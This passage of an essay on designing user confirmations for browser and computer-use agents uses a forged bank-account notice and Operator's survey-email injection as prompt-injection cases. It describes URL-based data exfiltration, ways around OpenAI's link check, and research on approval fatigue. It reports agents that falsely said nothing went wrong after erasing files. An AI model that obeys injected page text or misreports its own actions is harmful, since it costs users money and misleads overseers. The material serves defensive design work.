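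OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a similar arrangement for an agent working in the user's own Chrome browser. The user can allow a website for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. Another setting, which OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk", turns off the questions about websites. The agent must also ask each time before it reads the browsing history, and the user can't grant that permission permanently. Codex asks before using each desktop application, and the user can choose to always allow that application.

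Website permissions are easy to understand, but the agent can't use them to judge whose words to trust. The Chrome extension grants permission by host, such as "example.com". OpenAI recommends the extension for sites like Gmail and LinkedIn, where strangers write much of the content. Someone who always allows Gmail has approved a site that contains every email anyone sends them. In the water company case, the permission would help if the agent had strayed to a copy of the site at another address and the user noticed, but it wouldn't protect against a forged notice on the real site.

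Anthropic organises its settings around actions. Claude in Chrome has three modes:

- "Manually approve": Claude asks before each action in the newer side panel. In the classic panel, the user first approves a plan that lists the websites and the approach.
- "Automatically approve": Claude reviews each action for safety and blocks any that it judges unsafe. It then looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user, and if the blocks continue, it goes back to asking about each step.
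- "Skip all approvals": Claude doesn't pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

The automatic mode is the default in the newer panel. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* tells users to stop the task immediately if Claude opens unexpected websites or starts discussing unrelated topics. This advice is sound, but users can follow it only if they are watching, and the automatic mode is attractive because they don't have to. For work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic suggests watching closely or returning to manual approval.

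The current settings compare as follows:

| Product | Default | What always requires the user | Can the user switch asking off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Asks before each new website and before consequential actions | Signing in for the first time; confirming payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment | For websites, yes; for consequential actions, no |
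| ChatGPT's built-in desktop browser | Asks before each new website | Signing in when the browser has no active session | For websites, yes |
| Codex Chrome extension | Asks before each new website | Allowing access to browsing history | For websites, yes; for browsing history, no |
| Codex on Mac applications | Asks before using each application | macOS system permissions; approving an application for the first time | For chosen applications, yes |
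| Claude in Chrome, newer side panel | Reviews its own actions and asks when needed | Changing permission settings; granting authorisations; entering sensitive information; permanent deletions | Yes, although Anthropic says the listed actions still need permission |

Anthropic's statements about Claude in Chrome appear to conflict. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in the skip mode, but also that some actions need explicit permission in every mode. Perhaps the software stops requiring permission in skip mode, but the model still asks because it was trained to. If so, the remaining protection depends on a model that a prompt injection may already have deceived. Anyone who relies on this protection should test what the agent does in skip mode when it is about to delete something permanently.

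OpenAI's design is better for users who are tired of questions because it separates approval of websites from approval of actions. Users can stop approving every new address, and the agent still asks before a payment. Anthropic's ban on financial transactions protects better against theft because no setting removes it, but it also stops Claude in Chrome from finishing a bill payment.

Employers can restrict both companies' agents further. Anthropic lets administrators limit Claude to approved websites, and OpenAI offers similar controls that also cover desktop applications, uploads and downloads. These controls suit a workplace because an employee in a hurry can't click past them.

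### Which form suits the water bill

Paying the water bill can involve several doubts, and one form of hand-back won't settle them all.

The agent may first need to sign in to the user's account. It doesn't have the password, and it also has to show the website that the account holder is present, perhaps with a code sent to the user's phone. A takeover or a secure sign-in form is the right choice, because a question would put the password in the conversation and supervision wouldn't supply it. The agent should reach the login page through an address that the user has given or used before, because a takeover won't protect a user who types a password into a fake login page.

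Suppose the agent finds a notice that a company has a new bank account. The agent needs to know whether the company really changed banks. If the user knows or can check, asking a question is the easiest way to find out. The agent should ask before saving the new payee, when a "no" can still prevent all of the harm.

Watch mode would be a poor substitute for a question. The user would see the agent read a notice on the water company's page and type an account number into a form, which looks like ordinary progress, so only a user who was already suspicious would have a reason to intervene. A takeover wouldn't settle the doubt about the notice either, because the user would see the same notice. At most, typing the new number might make a careful person stop and think.

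Supervision is more useful in long jobs where no single step is important enough to ask about. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to match 200 payments to invoices in the company's accounts. Asking about every payment would be unreasonable, but if the agent keeps assigning payments to the wrong customer, a bookkeeper who is watching will notice within the first few entries and can stop it before it gets the rest wrong. Even here, I expect watching the first 20 entries and checking a sample of the others to work better than watching all 200.

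The water bill case is harder if the user doesn't know whether the notice is genuine and can't check yet, because the bill is missing and the company's phone line is closed until Monday. If the agent offers only "approve" and "reject", the user may guess. The agent should stop without saving the payee and report that the bill will remain unpaid until the user has checked the account with the company.

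With the invented figures from earlier, the average loss is 15.75 dollars if the user guesses and 13.50 if the agent silently pays the old account. If the agent stops, a user who calls the company before the due date loses only the time spent on the phone, but one who forgets pays a 15-dollar late fee whether or not the notice was genuine. If half of users call in time, stopping leads to an average loss of 7.50 dollars, plus the time spent on calls. Ignoring that time, stopping beats paying the old account as long as more than one user in ten settles the matter before the due date.

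The due date can change the best choice. If the bill is due on Saturday and nobody can reach the company until Monday, stopping guarantees the late fee. The agent should include the date in its report, because the user may prefer to pay the old account, where a mistake would probably cost 15 dollars rather than 180.

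## Writing a question the user can answer

A badly worded question can help the attacker even if the agent asks it in time. In the survey email example from the Operator system card, which OpenAI counts as a mitigated injection, the agent asked the user before opening the link or taking the survey. But in its question, the agent told the user that they had sent the email and asked for the survey to be completed.

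This repeated the attacker's story as fact. The user had asked the agent to check email and had never mentioned a survey. The agent knew at most that the message appeared to come from the user, and anyone can put another person's name on an email. A user who reads the question in a hurry sees their own assistant say they requested something, and may assume they forgot.

The system card has two ordinary confirmations, one before sending an email about a password reset and one before deleting labelled emails. Both can be short because the user made the request a moment earlier and remembers it. The survey question has the same friendly wording, so it gives the user no sign that somebody else may have made the request.

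A better question would be:

> "Your inbox contains a message asking me to fill in a survey. It has your name on it, but I can't tell whether you wrote it, and you only asked me to check your email. Did you send it? I haven't opened the link."

Most people can answer "Did you email yourself this survey?" at once, because it is about a fact they know. To answer "Should I proceed?", the user has to judge whether the action is safe, with less information than the agent had.

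### What the question should contain

OpenAI's developer guide recommends including more detail than Operator's question did. Under the guide, a confirmation should explain the action, the risk and how the agent will apply the data or change. If the action would share sensitive data, the agent should state what it will share, who will receive it and why. If the agent stops because it suspects a prompt injection, it should also tell the user what looks suspicious.

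Under these rules, the agent has to explain where a request came from only if the request looks suspicious. Operator described the survey as the user's own request, so these rules might not have changed its question. Whenever a page or message suggests an action, the agent should name that source, even if nothing seems suspicious.

The water bill shows what else the user needs. A poor question would be:

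> "The water company has changed its bank details. I need to add the new account to finish paying your bill. Should I proceed?"

A thief could hardly improve on this. The agent vouches for the change and leaves out the account number and the amount. It also makes a refusal sound like leaving the job half done. A good version takes longer to read:

> "I haven't paid your water bill yet. I found a request on the payment page for customers to pay into a new account, ending 4471, but I can't confirm that the company posted it. You have never paid this account, and last month's payment went to one ending 2093. If you approve, I will save the new account as a payee and send it 180 dollars, which you may not be able to get back. The account's owner will also see your name and customer number. If you say no, I won't do either, and the bill will still be due on 14 June. Has the company told you about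 this change? You can compare the number with a recent bill, or call the company on a number that you didn't get from this page."

In the first paragraph, the agent says where the request came from, without vouching for the notice, and explains how the payment differs from what the user would expect. "Pay the water bill" covers a payment to the usual account but doesn't obviously cover one to a stranger, and the two account numbers make the difference easy to see.

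The second paragraph describes the action and its effects, including the saved payee, which will still be there next month. It also explains what happens if the user refuses, because a user who fears losing their water supply or having to start the whole task again will lean towards agreeing. Attackers often add deadlines to exploit this, so the due date should come from the company's earlier bill or the user's own records, not from the notice.

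In the last paragraph, the agent asks for the missing fact and suggests how to find it. The warning about the phone number matters because a thief who can change an account number on a page can also change the phone number beside it.

This question is about 130 words long and takes perhaps half a minute to read. That is reasonable for a decision that comes up once every few years and could cost 180 dollars, but far too long for every payment. When nothing has changed, the agent only needs to ask, "Pay the water company 180 dollars, to the same account as last month?" Keeping routine questions short also makes a long one stand out.

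### What existing prompts show

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 coding, computer-use and enterprise agent systems, using public documentation. Fifteen of them ask the user to approve actions while the agent is working. The paper sorts such prompts by the information they give the user. In the table below, the last column applies each kind to the water bill:

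| What the prompt shows | Examples in the survey | The water bill |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | ChatGPT Actions; Manus, a general-purpose agent, by default | "Allow this action?" |
| The raw command or call | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default | "Left click at (512, 742)" |
| The command and the reason it is risky | Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, when it needs wider permissions | "Save a new payee and send it 180 dollars. You may not get the money back." |
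| The state before and after | Claude Code's file edits; code reviews in Devin, another coding agent | "Account ending 2093 → account ending 4471" |
| A plan | Devin | "Sign in, open the bill, pay it, save the receipt" |
| A summary with expandable details | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | "Pay the water company 180 dollars", with the account number under "Details" |

Wang and colleagues found that the most informative prompts accompany the rarest kinds of approval. Prompts to approve a file edit show the text before and after, and prompts to approve a whole plan show the plan. Most prompts ask about a single command and show little more than the command. A programmer can often judge a command, but nobody can judge the equivalent for a computer-use agent, a click at a pair of coordinates.

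More information does not always make a better prompt. The expandable summary can hold the most, and Wang and colleagues rate it the most detailed, but in the water bill example it hides the account number behind a click that a busy user won't make. The plan is easy to read but omits the payee. The comparison of two account numbers is the only prompt in the table that directly shows the user the change, and only "Allow this action?" and the raw click have fewer words. Wang and colleagues did not test the prompts on users, so their classification describes what people see but not how well they decide.

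There is some evidence that uninformative prompts contribute to real harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026, and counted an uninformative approval request among the causes in 31 of them. People mostly post such reports when something has gone wrong, and some of the reports describe weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone, so the figure doesn't measure how often a vague prompt leads to damage. But the reports show that a product can ask for approval and still leave the user unable to prevent the problem.

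The most common fault was that the prompt showed a command but not its effect. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement, and searched for both the old and the new word. A user would need to know several commands to work out that this line only changed one word. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets everything in the script run.

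### Showing which data would leave

Users find it especially hard to see what data an action would send, because the agent can send it without typing anything into a form. When a browser opens a web address, the site receives the whole address. An attacker can therefore get an agent to open an address on the attacker's site with private information added to it, then read that information in the site's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that this can happen in the background, while the agent loads an image or previews a link, so the user may never notice.

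OpenAI describes its countermeasure, Safe Url, as a way to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applied this to pages the agent opened in Atlas, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research tool. Applications that the agent creates or uses inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox, a closed environment that can detect unexpected communications and ask the user for consent.

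OpenAI maintains an index of public web addresses, which it collects without access to users' conversations or accounts. Before the agent loads an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the index. An address in the index existed independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the address is missing, ChatGPT treats it as unverified and either sends the agent to a different site or warns the user.

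OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found it insufficient. A trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

The check therefore establishes only that an address is unfamiliar, not that it contains private data. The user sees a warning, titled "Check this link is safe", that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation. The warning displays the address, but the user has to find any private data in it. This is easy in the example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, where a user in London asks about cars for sale nearby and gets a link ending in "car_search/London". But if an attacker has the agent encode "London" as a string of random-looking letters, the address will look like many harmless ones.

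The check can also flag harmless links and miss harmful ones. Some websites opt out of OpenAI's index, so ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to them, though most of those links are presumably harmless. In principle, an attacker could also publish a page for each of a thousand cities and wait for OpenAI to index them. If the agent then opened the page for the user's city, the attacker would learn where the user lives, even though every address had passed the check. OpenAI claims only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain private data.

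Even so, other products should copy two features of this design. A check outside the model decides when to warn the user, so an injection can't prevent the warning by manipulating the model. The user also sees the actual address rather than the agent's description of it. Designers could apply the same approach to forms by having the software read the fields just before submission and display something like "This will send your name, customer number and date of birth to example.com". For sensitive data, the message would have to appear before the agent starts typing.

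### Facts from the software, reasons from the model

The survey question went wrong because the model that had read the attacker's email also wrote the description for the user. A model that has accepted a false claim will repeat it as true. An injection can also include instructions for the wording, such as "tell the user this is a routine update". If the model is the user's only source of information, the attacker can influence both the action and the description the user relies on to judge it.

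In the reports of file damage where the agent's reaction was known, Zhong and colleagues found that the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. One agent said that no problems had occurred just after it had erased a file. These accounts came after the damage, but a model that can't reliably describe what it has just done shouldn't be the only source of information about what it is about to do.

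OpenAI tells developers to put safety controls in the application as well as in the model's instructions. Similarly, the application and the model should each write part of a confirmation. The application should take the payee, account number and amount from the pending action, and the payment history from the bank's records. The model should write the part that requires an understanding of the task, such as the reason for the payment and where it found the new account.

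Suppose the model treats the forged notice as genuine and writes "This is the water company's usual monthly payment." Above it, the application displays "New payee, account ending 4471, never paid before". The user can see that these statements conflict without knowing anything about prompt injection. This only works if the application shows its facts in a fixed place that the model's text can't cover or imitate. OpenAI warns that injections can be page elements disguised as system messages, so the whole prompt should also appear outside the web page.

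Software can sometimes report the effect of a command too. Zhong and colleagues built a file system (the part of a computer that stores and retrieves files) that sits between the agent and the user's files. In their example, an agent builds a program that contains a malicious component. An ordinary prompt would show a harmless-looking build command. Their system lets the command start without a prompt. When the malicious component tries to read the private key the user needs to log in to other computers, the system blocks it and asks the user about that file. Many people would refuse that request, even though few could have judged the build command.

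A browser can read a page's address and the contents of a form, and it can hold back a request before it leaves the computer, but it can't determine what the website will do with that request. A button's label is not a reliable guide, because the page's author wrote it, and a button marked "Continue" may complete a payment. The application should therefore present as fact only what it can verify, and label the rest as the model's interpretation.

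The application has one advantage when the agent calls a defined function instead of clicking, because it can read the details of the action from the call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes software outside the model that checks each such call before it runs, using labels that track where data came from. When the agent wants to send a document, the software compares the recipients with the people allowed to read it. The call contains both the recipients and the document, so the same software could show them to the user exactly as they appear there.

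### What a yes covers

Another fault in Operator's survey question was that it sought approval to open the link and take the survey together, before the agent had seen the survey. The survey might have asked for a favourite colour or a work password, and a yes would have seemed to cover either. Under OpenAI's later rule against bundling unclear future steps, the agent would have asked about opening the link, looked at the form, and then asked whether to send particular answers to a particular recipient.

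Many prompts offer an answer that approves more than the user has seen. In the Codex example, one answer was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", where "sed -i" is a command that edits files. The user saw a change to one word in one file, but this answer would also have allowed later edits to other files, because Codex matches such rules against the beginning of a command. Wang and colleagues found that an option to remember the answer is the most common design in current products. This option should at least be a separate choice, with its own description of what the agent could do from then on.

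The button's label can help keep an approval narrow. "Pay 180 dollars to account ending 4471" is better than "Yes" because the user reads the limits of the approval while giving it. A typed reply needs more care. If the user answers the water bill question with "fine, just sort it out", the agent should treat this as approval of the payment it described, not of any other requests that appear on the page afterward.

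Some developer tools also let the user correct an action before approving it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user approve, edit or reject an action. If the user replaces the account number in a payment with the one on an old bill, the application should show the corrected payment and apply the approval to that version.

Asking for broader approvals can be reasonable. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email containing ten tasks, each of which would normally need the user's approval. Their agent can instead ask the user once to endorse the email, then carry out all ten. This works well if the user has read the email and knows who wrote it. However, they kept individual approvals for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. For example, a user may want to send a tax return to an accountant but not to anyone else.

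Asking the user to endorse the water company's website would be dangerous for the water bill. Most customers would say they trust the site, and the agent would then trust the forged notice as much as everything else on the page. The agent should instead ask about account 4471, which the user can check against an old bill.

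## How often people approve without checking

A clear question about the new bank account protects the water company's customer only if the customer reads it, can work out the answer and hasn't already told the agent to stop asking. Users who stop reading need fewer questions, or important questions that look different from the rest. Users who read carefully but can't tell whether the action is safe need a fact they can check or somebody better placed to decide. If users switch the questions off, only protections that don't depend on their answers still work.

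Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. It is one cause of rubber-stamping, or approving a request without checking it. Most of the evidence on both comes from coding agents, whose users are mainly programmers looking at commands, so the figures are only a rough guide to how people respond when a browser agent asks about a payment.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

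Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the approval rate alone. If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful user approves nearly all of them too. Suppose three invented users each receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful:

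| User | Harmless requests approved (of 990) | Harmful requests approved (of 10) | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything and misses one danger | 990 | 1 | 99.1% |
| Approves everything unread | 990 | 10 | 100% |
| Often wants things done differently, but never notices danger | 960 | 10 | 97% |

Approval rates are hard to interpret. The user with the lowest rate is exactly as unsafe as the one who approves everything, and the careful user's rate is within a percentage point of the careless user's. A rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that the models made fewer bad requests.

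Harmful requests are probably rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions that agents had requested through Anthropic's API and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. Irreversibility is an imperfect measure of harm, but the figure suggests that approving many requests in a row is often the right response.

Anthropic makes a better argument by comparing individual requests with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A person who rejects a plan has usually read at least some of it, so these users do pay attention to some of what the agent shows them. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they would spot an attack in a plan.

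To measure how often people approve requests they should refuse, researchers need the approval rate for harmful requests alone, so they must know which requests were harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about actions an agent had proposed, some unsafe and some legitimate, using one of four interfaces. This design lets researchers count the unsafe actions people approve and the legitimate ones they refuse. They need both counts because a person who refuses everything approves no unsafe actions but also blocks every legitimate one.

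### Users who stop reading

Anthropic ran a much larger experiment of this kind on its own prompts. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

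Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, and the other 910 approved it. This is far stronger evidence of a problem than the 97% figure, because all 910 approvals were mistakes.

About 17% of testers refused a dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. That looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

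The early figure is more worrying because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command before they had much time to get tired of prompts. Fatigue therefore doesn't fully explain the approvals, and asking less often could at best have brought the refusal rate back to 17%. The experiment recorded what testers clicked, not what they read, so some may have read the command and failed to see the danger.

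Ordinary users might do better because they have their own files to lose. The testers had nothing at stake in a borrowed environment and may have assumed that the study's designers had made it safe. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The failure was large enough that the result is hard to dismiss, but Anthropic published it to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, a model that approves, blocks or escalates an agent's actions in the user's place. An independent repeat with people working on their own projects would be valuable.

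Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Designers should therefore be wary of having a product offer to stop asking after 20 approvals in a row, since the user may only have been in a hurry.

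According to the same study, agents look for another way to complete the task after a user denies a request. This is often useful, but it makes refusing more work than approving, because a user who refuses may soon face another prompt for a slightly different action.

Wang and colleagues point out that coding agents can produce dozens of prompts in a single task. Computer-use agents that follow a policy like OpenAI's should ask less often. A person paying household bills won't get 50 prompts in one sitting, but after a year of approving the same ten payments each month, they may approve them out of habit. An hour-long experiment can't detect this.

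Short experiments that ask people to answer carefully probably also underestimate how often people approve things unread. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) began with such a request, then took participants through a simulated day in which an assistant sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. The session involved 18 actions and lasted about 15 minutes. This is a sensible way to compare permission systems, but people rarely get a reminder to answer carefully in everyday use.

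### What browser warnings add

Web browsers have asked people to make security decisions for much longer than agents have, and many people conclude that users rarely pay attention. Wang and colleagues, for example, write that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings, which a browser shows when it can't confirm that a connection is secure.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), the best-known field study, found more encouraging results in Chrome and Firefox data on more than 25 million warnings shown to real users. People continued past 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings but only about a third of Firefox's. They continued past the most serious warnings, for malware and phishing, about a quarter of the time in Chrome and a tenth of the time in Firefox. Differences between the two browsers' users may explain some of the gap, but Akhawe and Felt concluded that the design of a warning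 can matter a lot.

A person who continues past an SSL warning to a familiar site may also be right, because many of these warnings appear when an honest website has set up its security badly. These rates therefore have the same weakness as the 97% approval rate, although the malware and phishing warnings were more likely to be correct.

Repetition dulls attention. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they viewed security warnings. Activity in the regions that process vision fell sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and further after that. Warnings whose appearance changed held people's attention better. The drop after a single repetition fits Anthropic's result, where testers did badly even early in the session.

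Redesigning a warning can change what people do without helping them understand it better. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) redesigned Chrome's warning to make the safe choice prominent and the way past it harder to find. Nearly 30% more users then chose to stay safe, but the researchers said they had failed to write a warning that people understood well.

That success depended on knowing the better answer in advance. A browser warning appears because something looks wrong, and leaving the page is nearly always safe. An agent's confirmation prompt usually appears when the agent is about to do something the user asked for, so the best answer is usually yes. A prompt that pushed everyone towards "no" would block most of the payments users want to make, such as a monthly water bill, and users would soon learn to resist it.

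Agents can use Chrome's approach for the rare cases that resemble a browser warning, such as a suspected injection or a payment to a new account. The prompt could make stopping the easy option and require an extra step to continue. It should also look quite different from the routine payment prompt, because users who have seen the routine one ten times this month have learned to ignore it.

### Users who read but cannot judge

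The experiments described so far don't show whether participants were careless or confused. In other studies, participants were told directly to look for errors, and many still failed to find them.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a browser. Each study had 12 participants who worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents. In the first, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve actions. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit a technical problem, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In the pizza-ordering task, one participant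 read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

The final study tested whether a better display would help. Each participant judged whether eight finished answers were correct; half were wrong. For four answers, participants saw the agent's ordinary record of its steps. For the other four, they saw a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. They could use the browser freely and had about five minutes for each answer.

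Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% with the old display to 77.1% with the new one, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught no more errors, accepting 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The improvement came entirely from correct answers, because participants wrongly rejected two of them with the old display and none with the new one.

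The new display also made people surer of their mistakes. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the old display and 4.82 with the new one. Part of the reason may be that the new display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had marked as met, even when the agent was wrong. Twelve people is a very small sample, but confirmation prompts could create the same danger, because a check mark beside "Payee verified" would reassure the water company's customer no matter how the agent had verified the payee.

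*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent sometimes succeeded, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did, and what they said about it. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Many had made an effort to check the work, but they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem, or they saw evidence of a defect and misinterpreted it. Telling such people to check more carefully would mostly lead them to do more of the same kinds of checks.

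*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes some developers who, when they can't easily review an agent's code, treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct. This shortcut is reasonable as long as the tests cover the part that went wrong. Checking that the web address is correct is a similar shortcut for someone paying a bill.

People are also poor at telling which parts of a page someone has tampered with. In *SusBench* (2025), researchers inserted manipulative elements, such as pop-ups and offers of protection plans, into websites and asked people to complete tasks there. Afterwards, 25 of the 29 participants said they believed the elements came from the websites. The participants weren't supervising an agent. The inserted material also closely resembled what they normally saw on shopping sites, but the forged payment notice would look normal too.

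The most direct evidence on watching a computer-use agent comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. The study used 16 kinds of manipulative page design, known as dark patterns, and compared people working alone with people supervising an agent in an arrangement similar to Operator's watch mode. Supervisors could observe the agent, override it and let it resume. These are the shares of cases in which people avoided some of the manipulations:

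| Manipulation | Working alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance against the user's interest | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Information hidden from the user | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Across all 16 patterns, supervisors did better on ten, equally well on four and worse on two. The paper reports an improvement on 14, which matches its table only if the ties count. Supervision clearly helped in this experiment, but two-thirds of the supervised cases with hidden information still ended badly.

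It helped because participants often ended a task when the agent did something they didn't expect, such as agreeing to terms without scrolling through them. They escaped the manipulation without recognising it, and reported noticing fewer dark patterns than people working alone. Their attention narrowed to what the agent was doing. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

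This kind of protection works only when the agent's behaviour looks strange, and obeying the forged payment notice would not.

Tang and colleagues also found that when the agent explicitly asked for approval, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action before confirming it. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's experiment, because the participants knew they were in a study and were asked few questions. It suggests that people will look at a question about a purchase when it doesn't arrive among dozens of others. Whether they can then answer it depends on what they know and what information the prompt includes.

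### Users who switch the questions off

The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that Claude Code still showed. It leaves out users who had turned the prompts off, so it misses the people who found them most annoying.

In Anthropic's February 2026 analysis, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions used the product very heavily and may have been unusually willing to trust it from the beginning. Some of the increase may therefore reflect who stayed rather than a change in behaviour.

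Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that they still oversee Claude, but by watching and stepping in when necessary instead of approving each step. That is plausible for programming, where people can often undo a bad edit. But the common reasons for interrupting were mostly about getting the work done. In 32% of cases users wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also can't undo a bank transfer that has already gone through.

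By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking for approval. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% had rules such as "allow anything that starts with python", which look limited but permit almost as much, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off completely.

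Someone who turns off every prompt knows they have done so, but a person who writes the Python rule may believe they have approved only one harmless tool. Similarly, someone who always allows a webmail site may think they have only let the agent read messages.

Automatic approval was among the causes in 80 (28%) of the 290 public reports of damage that Zhong and colleagues analysed. One Cursor user disabled the protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a reason to disable the protection for only that one job, so a setting that expired when the job was finished might have prevented the loss.

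The way Zhong and colleagues gathered these reports limits what we can conclude from the 28%. They found 205 in GitHub issues, where programmers report faults in software, and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security weaknesses. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. Only 158 reports described confirmed harm, while the others showed a possible attack or a flaw.

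As with the uninformative prompts, a share of these reports doesn't measure how often automatic approval leads to harm. Comparing the 28% with the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts also doesn't show whether prompts make a difference, because the reports cover 13 products and more than two years, while the quarter describes one product in the summer of 2026. People who post on GitHub may also set up their agents differently from other users.

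Better wording does little for users who have turned the questions off, because they won't see it. A product can instead ask rarely enough that fewer people want to turn the questions off, or keep a few questions that can't be turned off. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps such questions for payments and bookings.

### What the interruptions cost

Designers need to know what each question costs the user, but the available measurements cover only parts of that cost.

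In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants took nearly four minutes on average to check one finished answer (233 seconds with the old display and 221 with the new one). Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which is thorough but removes much of the benefit of having an agent. Several said they wouldn't make this effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

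The agent may also stand idle while it waits for an answer. Eight of the 12 participants in the first of those studies wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. When they returned, they had to work out what had happened from a long, repetitive record. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point. The researchers described this effect of interrupted attention but didn't time it.

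In the study by Tang and colleagues, eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants also ended tasks early when the agent surprised them. This protected them from some manipulations but left their tasks unfinished, which designers should count as a loss even when stopping was wise.

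Other figures measure the burden indirectly. Anthropic says that users of its automatic reviewer in team and enterprise accounts submit about 25% more code changes for review. But these users chose the feature, and busy programmers have the most to gain from it, so the prompts may explain only part of the difference. Kolluri and colleagues count the approvals an agent needs in the tasks it completes, assuming that the person grants each one. This count is useful for comparing two agents, but it treats a one-second click the same as a four-minute investigation.

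The four-minute average is better treated as the time a thorough check takes. None of these figures measures how much time a person loses to a single confirmation prompt from a computer-use agent, including the time needed to get back to other work.

A thorough check can be worth making even if it takes four minutes. If the water company's customer values their time at 20 dollars an hour, the check costs 1.33 dollars. With the invented figures from the first section, a correct answer about the changed account saves 13.50 dollars on average compared with ignoring the notice. But checking all 120 ordinary payments in a year with the same care would take eight hours and cost 160 dollars, nearly as much as the bill.

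## Asking less often without losing protection

The water company's customer makes 120 payments a year, and perhaps one involves a changed account. Designers would like the agent to ask about that payment and not the other 119. They can let the user give permission in advance, confine the agent to a place where its mistakes do little harm, or have software check its actions. These methods all reduce the number of questions, but they also give an attacker a new target.

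### Permission given in advance

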